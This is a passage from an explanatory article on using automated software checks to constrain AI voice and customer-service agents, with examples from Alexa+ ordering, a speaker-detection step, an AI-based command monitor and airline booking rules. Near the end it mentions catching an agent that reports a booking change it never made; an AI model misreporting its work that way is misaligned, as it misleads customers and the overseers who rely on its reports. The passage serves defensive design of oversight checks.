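Automated checks can catch errors that callers can't judge. Software can compare a proposed change with the fare rules, confirm that an address exists, or refuse a refund larger than the original payment. When Alexa+ places an order, the seller's software already checks that the seller can deliver to the address before it accepts payment. Amazon also requires sellers to recognise repeats of a payment request for at least 24 hours, so that a lost connection doesn't cause a second charge, which no caller could detect by listening to a summary.

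A check can also determine whether a remark is a request to the agent. Latif and colleagues added a separate step between the agent and its tools that considers who is speaking and whether they are addressing the agent. On recorded audio, this reduced the share of remarks to other people that the agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The agent still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming every clarifying question was answered correctly. It failed to serve about one in six, which is a high failure rate for a customer-service line.

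Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but it was another AI model, and a second model may misread a rule the same way as the first. A second model also would not reliably settle the Newark customer's case, which three models had already disagreed about.

It is safer to put such a rule in ordinary software. The Alibaba researchers distinguish between a model that has learned to follow a policy and permissions that the tools themselves enforce. When they train their model, they compare the final state of the database with the required one and reject any change outside a permitted set. An airline could run a similar check on live bookings, and repeat it afterwards to catch an agent that reports a change it never made.

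The airline would first have to decide what its rule means and pay someone to write it into the booking system, including the exceptions. Any mistakes would affect every customer, and employees would have to override the software for some valid requests. The software also can't determine what the caller wants. It could check that the Newark customer's ticket permits the change and calculate the price, and the agent could then ask him whether he wants the nonstop flight at that price.
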